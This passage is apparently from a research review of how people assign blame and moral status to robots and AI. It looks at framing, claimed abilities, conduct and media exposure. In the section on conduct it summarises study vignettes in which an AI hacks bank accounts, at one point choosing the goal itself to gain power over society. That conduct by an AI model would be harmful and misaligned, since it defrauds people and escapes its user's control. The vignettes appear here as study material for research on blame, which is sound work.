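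Reactance is the least supported part of the account, since neither experiment measured it. Boos, Herzog and colleagues (2022), in *A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction*, treat reactance as the motivation to restore a freedom that seems threatened, with anger and negative thoughts as its signs. They count a response as reactance only if the person noticed and understood the robot's message, which a mismatch cannot establish. Reactance can be measured with statements such as "The message tried to pressure me" and "This message makes me feel irritated," both used in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants. Researchers had also measured reactance to robots before, in *Effects of Robot Facial Characteristics and Gender in Persuasive Human-Robot Interaction*, but the robot in that experiment gave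 advice, which people can feel as pressure. Ray only described how she decides what to do, and it is hard to see what freedom that would threaten.

### The Normal rule as a shortcut

Banks and Koban attribute the liberty effect to a mental shortcut from "normal" to "morally reasonable". They argue that normality is an abstract and familiar idea, so it comes to mind easily and lets people judge quickly from little information.

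There is good evidence that how common a behavior is influences how moral people think it is. Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018) confirmed this in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, found in six studies with 2,671 participants that people revise their moral beliefs when they learn how common a behavior is. But those participants received information about the behavior they were judging. Ray said only that she tries to conform. She never told the students that it is common to put a bully in his own trap, so they had to infer that themselves.

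Goodness ratings outside the liberty scenario don't fit the shortcut either. In Study 3, the Normal group gave the lowest average rating of the five groups for cheating at trivia (2.64, compared with 3.00 to 3.79 in the others) and for defying a boss.

If the effect on responsibility is real, Ray's remark that she sometimes holds back from what she would like to do fits it better. A robot that does what society expects instead of what it wants might seem less responsible for its acts, good or bad. But that should also have lowered perceived responsibility in the other scenarios and in Study 2, where Banks and Koban found no significant effect. They concede that, in the worst case, all their significant results are due to chance, and chance is also the simplest explanation for the liberty effect.

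## Do descriptions by media and developers change moral judgments of robots and AI?

Banks and Koban did not test this question, because the robot described itself in both of their experiments. Other researchers have tested outside descriptions, more often of AI systems than of robots. Some reworded a text without changing its facts, some made claims about what the machine can think or feel, and some changed what the machine did. They also measured different outcomes. People can believe that a robot knows right from wrong without blaming it for its actions, or blame it without trusting it less.

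### Wording

Critics of anthropomorphic language, which attributes human abilities to a machine, worry that it misleads the public about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested its effects on 815 US adults with no background in computer science or AI. Most of them (718) read seven or eight pages of neutral articles, either about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or about recommendation systems, which companies use to suggest films and products. Each set of articles came in two versions, one with anthropomorphic language and one without. For example, the first version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", which the second changed to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI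 system from most to least responsible in six short cases of harm, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer wrong information about allergies.

The wording made almost no difference. The AI system's average rank, on a scale from 1 to 3, changed by 0.01 among people who had read the anthropomorphic versions and by 0.02 among the others. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. They count a factor above 3 as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong. The factors in favor of no effect were 6.67 for the user's responsibility, 6.36 for the developer's and 7.32 for the AI's. The survey had ten other outcomes, including whether AI will replace human experts and whether people could lose control of it, and the evidence also favored no effect on nine of them.

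These figures are better evidence against a noticeable effect than against a small one. A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers would expect if there were one, and here they expected about a quarter of a rank. When they halved that size, the separate analyses of language models and recommendation systems gave only inconclusive results on responsibility.

The remaining 97 participants read texts warning of catastrophic risks from AI, and these did change some opinions. On five-point scales, ratings of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 and confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85, whereas both rose slightly in the other groups. Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. But even the warnings had no clear effect on how participants ranked responsibility. The evidence favored no change for users and developers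 and was inconclusive for the AI, so it is uncertain whether any text of this length would have changed the rankings. Rankings are also a coarse measure, because someone can come to see the AI as somewhat more responsible and still rank it last.

In that experiment, the edited articles were about AI in general, and everyone judged identically worded cases. Rewording the account of the harmful event itself might have more effect. Such wording affects how people judge humans. In an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky, readers blamed a woman more for a fire when they read that she toppled a candle than when they read that "the candle toppled". Researchers at the University of South Carolina tested this with AI in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025). In their study, 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose advice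 put several people in the hospital. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error" by recommending a dangerous cold remedy. In the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I., and the company was given a more active role. The students then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

The AI's average rating was 49.9 in the agent version and 49.1 in the instrument version. The researchers found an effect only when they accounted for students' experience with AI. Students with little experience held the AI more responsible when the text presented it as an agent, but experienced students did not (p = 0.032 for the interaction). The researchers think people who already understand AI have less need to think of it as a person. But the students rated their experience after reading the story, so the story could have influenced their ratings.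 Frame match in Banks and Koban's studies has the same problem. And Hou and colleagues found almost no effect in a sample that excluded anyone with training in the field, although most of their participants had used a chatbot.

The result for the company matters in practice because some companies have already argued that they are not legally responsible for what their AI tells people. The South Carolina researchers report that the agent version led people to hold the company less responsible. The raw average rating was higher for the agent version (72.1) than for the instrument version (69.3), but the researchers consider these averages uninformative because the ratings cluster at a few values, such as 50 and 100.

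The signs of the published coefficients suggest another explanation. In the model for the AI's responsibility, a negative coefficient means lower ratings in the instrument version, and the coefficient for the company's responsibility is also negative. If both models used the same coding, students with little experience held the company less responsible after the instrument version, as the averages would suggest, and only the more experienced students shifted responsibility away from the company when the AI was the agent.

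The closest evidence on how wording affects views of robots measures how humanlike they seem, not moral judgments. The South Carolina researchers cite a study by Kopp and colleagues in which factory workers saw a robot as more humanlike when the text called it Paul and said it waited "patiently" through the lunch break. Kopp and colleagues could not replicate the result with technology students.

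### Claimed abilities

A description can also make claims about a machine's abilities. Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020), in *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, showed 77 people online a picture of NAO, a humanoid robot, with a text that suggested either a high or a low degree of mind. They meant both texts to convey the same facts, so this experiment falls between a test of wording and a test of claimed abilities. The high-mind text raised ratings of the robot's mind by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. In a second online experiment, with 62 people, videos of the robot behaving sociably had a similar effect.

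Neither effect was significant when 99 students at Uppsala University each read one of the descriptions and then played a puzzle game with the robot itself. Perceived mind averaged 2.50 on a five-point scale after the high-mind text and 2.31 after the low-mind text. Moral concern, or how people think they should treat the robot, was practically the same (5.13 and 5.12).

Wallkötter and colleagues tentatively suggest that meeting a robot in person gives people so much other information that a description loses its influence. Their data do not establish this, because the difference between the text's effects online and in person was not significant (p = 0.069). The suggestion also would not explain Banks and Koban's results, because Ray's stated rule had little effect even on video.

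Claims about emotion can change what people think a robot understands. In *Perceived Morality of Robot and Human Transgressors Varies By Perceived Ability to Feel*, Georgiou, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) gave 720 people a backstory about a robot or a human, then showed them a video of that robot or human pushing someone down. Two of the four backstories described emotional capacities, one described cognitive capacities and one was a default. Participants thought robots with an emotional backstory had more moral knowledge, emotional knowledge and desire than other robots. For humans, the backstory that made a difference was the cognitive one, which lowered their perceived moral and emotional knowledge.

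These are judgments about the robot's mind rather than about the push. If people think the robot has more moral knowledge, they could judge it more harshly because it would have known that pushing people is wrong, or more favorably because they take that knowledge as a sign of good character. Participants thought the robot and the human had similarly high intent, but generally saw the human as more moral.

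Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, surveyed 180 people about who was responsible for incidents based on real ones, such as photo software that labeled Black people as gorillas. People who attributed more mind to an AI gave it a larger share of the responsibility, but its average share was only 8%, compared with 40% for the programmer and 35% for the company.

The survey could show only a correlation, so Joo ran two experiments in which some participants read about an AI with a human persona. In the first, 163 people judged either an AI that had put high-status people first in line for COVID-19 vaccines or one that had censored important news. The vaccine AI was described either only as "an artificial intelligence" or as "Tay", a tall man of 30 who likes hiking and coffee and has a dog. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the AI's fault at 3.03 on average with a persona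 and 2.36 without one (p = 0.02). The persona did not change how much people liked or trusted the AI. It also did not reduce the company's fault, which averaged 6.04 with the persona and 5.63 without it (p = 0.08).

In the second experiment, 101 people divided responsibility for showing violent videos to a three-year-old. Some read about "Tony", an AI described as having situational awareness, making intentional decisions and liking to play guitar. They gave Tony 10.2% of the responsibility and the company 23.2%, compared with 5.8% and 29.5% when the AI had no persona. Joo takes this as an initial sign that a humanlike AI could be a scapegoat for its maker.

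The evidence for scapegoating is weak. The shares had to add up to 100%, so a larger share for the AI meant a smaller share for someone else. When participants in the first experiment could assign blame without this limit, they did not blame the company any less. Joo also used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference in only one direction and so halve the p value. The published values are 0.04 for the AI and 0.045 for the company, and two-tailed tests would give about 0.09 for both. A one-tailed test is especially hard to justify for the company, because Joo had not predicted which of the human parties would be blamed less.

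The increase in blame for the AI itself has better support, since it appeared in both of Joo's experiments. Banks and Koban made no similar comparison, because every participant met the same robot, which had a name and a voice. Joo collected the data in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and people who now talk to chatbots every day may react differently to an AI with a name and hobbies.

### Conduct

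A machine's behavior can affect moral judgments much more than descriptions of the machine do. Banks tested the effect of behavior before the framing experiments, and that work led her and Koban to choose ambiguous scenarios for them. In an online experiment, 402 US adults watched a robot or a woman respond to moral dilemmas by either always upholding the relevant moral foundation or always violating it. Participants gave both the robot and the woman higher goodness ratings for upholding each of the six foundations. When 92 people did the same in person, the result held for every foundation except loyalty. In the in-person fairness dilemma, the robot averaged 6.33 for upholding and 2.14 for violating, a gap of more than four points on a seven-point scale. In the framing experiments, the ground rules had their clearest effect in the care scenario, where the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated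 rules was only one point.

The agent's conduct had less effect on how responsible people held it. People who met the agent in person held it more responsible for violating moral norms than for upholding them, again except for loyalty, but any such differences were negligible online. The agent also gave a reason for each choice, so its justification changed along with its act, and both may have contributed to the four-point gap.

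In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) kept the harmful act the same and changed who decided on it. About 160 people in the UK and the US each read one of three stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI and its user were to blame.

| Who decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
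|---|---|---|
| The user set the goal of making money and ordered the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user set the goal and the AI chose to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

People blamed the AI 26 points more when it had chosen the method. The rewording in the Dr. A.I. experiment changed the AI's average responsibility rating by less than one point on nearly the same scale, though the two stories otherwise have little in common. People blamed the AI no more in the third story, where it had further autonomy and sought money to gain power over society, than when it was trying to do what the user had asked.

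Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles. A human who hacked the accounts on an AI's orders received 87 points of blame, compared with 47 for an AI that did so on a human's orders. Banks's participants mostly gave humans and robots the same goodness ratings for the same behavior, so people may consider an act equally bad whoever does it, yet blame a machine less for following instructions. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had either ignored a failed safety test or never run one. Participants then blamed the user less, most clearly when the user had not asked for anything illegal, but blamed the AI about as much as before.

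These stories differ in their facts, whereas the wording experiments hold the facts constant. Journalists and companies choose which facts to mention as well as how to word them. A news report that left out the user's order to hack would probably make the AI look more blameworthy, although Carro and Lagnado did not test omissions. Wording experiments may therefore underestimate the influence of media and developers.

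### Long-term media exposure

The experiments described so far measured reactions to one text, video or meeting. According to cultivation theory, news and entertainment can also influence people slowly, through repeated exposure.

Banks (2020), in *Optimus Primed*, looked for evidence of this in a survey of 410 US adults. Participants named robot characters they remembered from print, screen and interactive media, and rated how good each character was and how much sympathy they felt for it. They then watched a video of a real robot and rated its mental and moral capacities and how much they trusted it. They did not judge anything the robot had done, so the survey provides no evidence about blame.

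The number of characters people recalled was unrelated to their ratings of the real robot (p = 0.88). An earlier study by Sundar and colleagues, which Banks partly repeated, had linked remembering more film robots to lower anxiety about robots. The published degrees of freedom imply that Banks's analysis included only 49 of the 410 participants, so the null result is weaker evidence than one from the full sample would be.

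Feelings about the characters did matter, and Banks suggests that sympathy for fictional robots becomes a shortcut for judging real ones. But the link is weak. Banks reports that it explains 77.5% of the variance shared between the two sets of ratings, though the Wilks' lambda of 0.915 corresponds to an overlap of only about 8.5%. The 77.5% may be the main pattern's portion of that overlap. The link may also have nothing to do with media, since a person who readily sympathizes with machines may feel for both WALL-E and a real robot.

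Stein and Banks ran an experiment on "parasocial contact", in which people encounter robots through media instead of in person. Many of the participants' beliefs and attitudes did not change, but positive or negative portrayals slightly changed their ideas of what humanoid robots are and how much social distance they wanted to keep from them.
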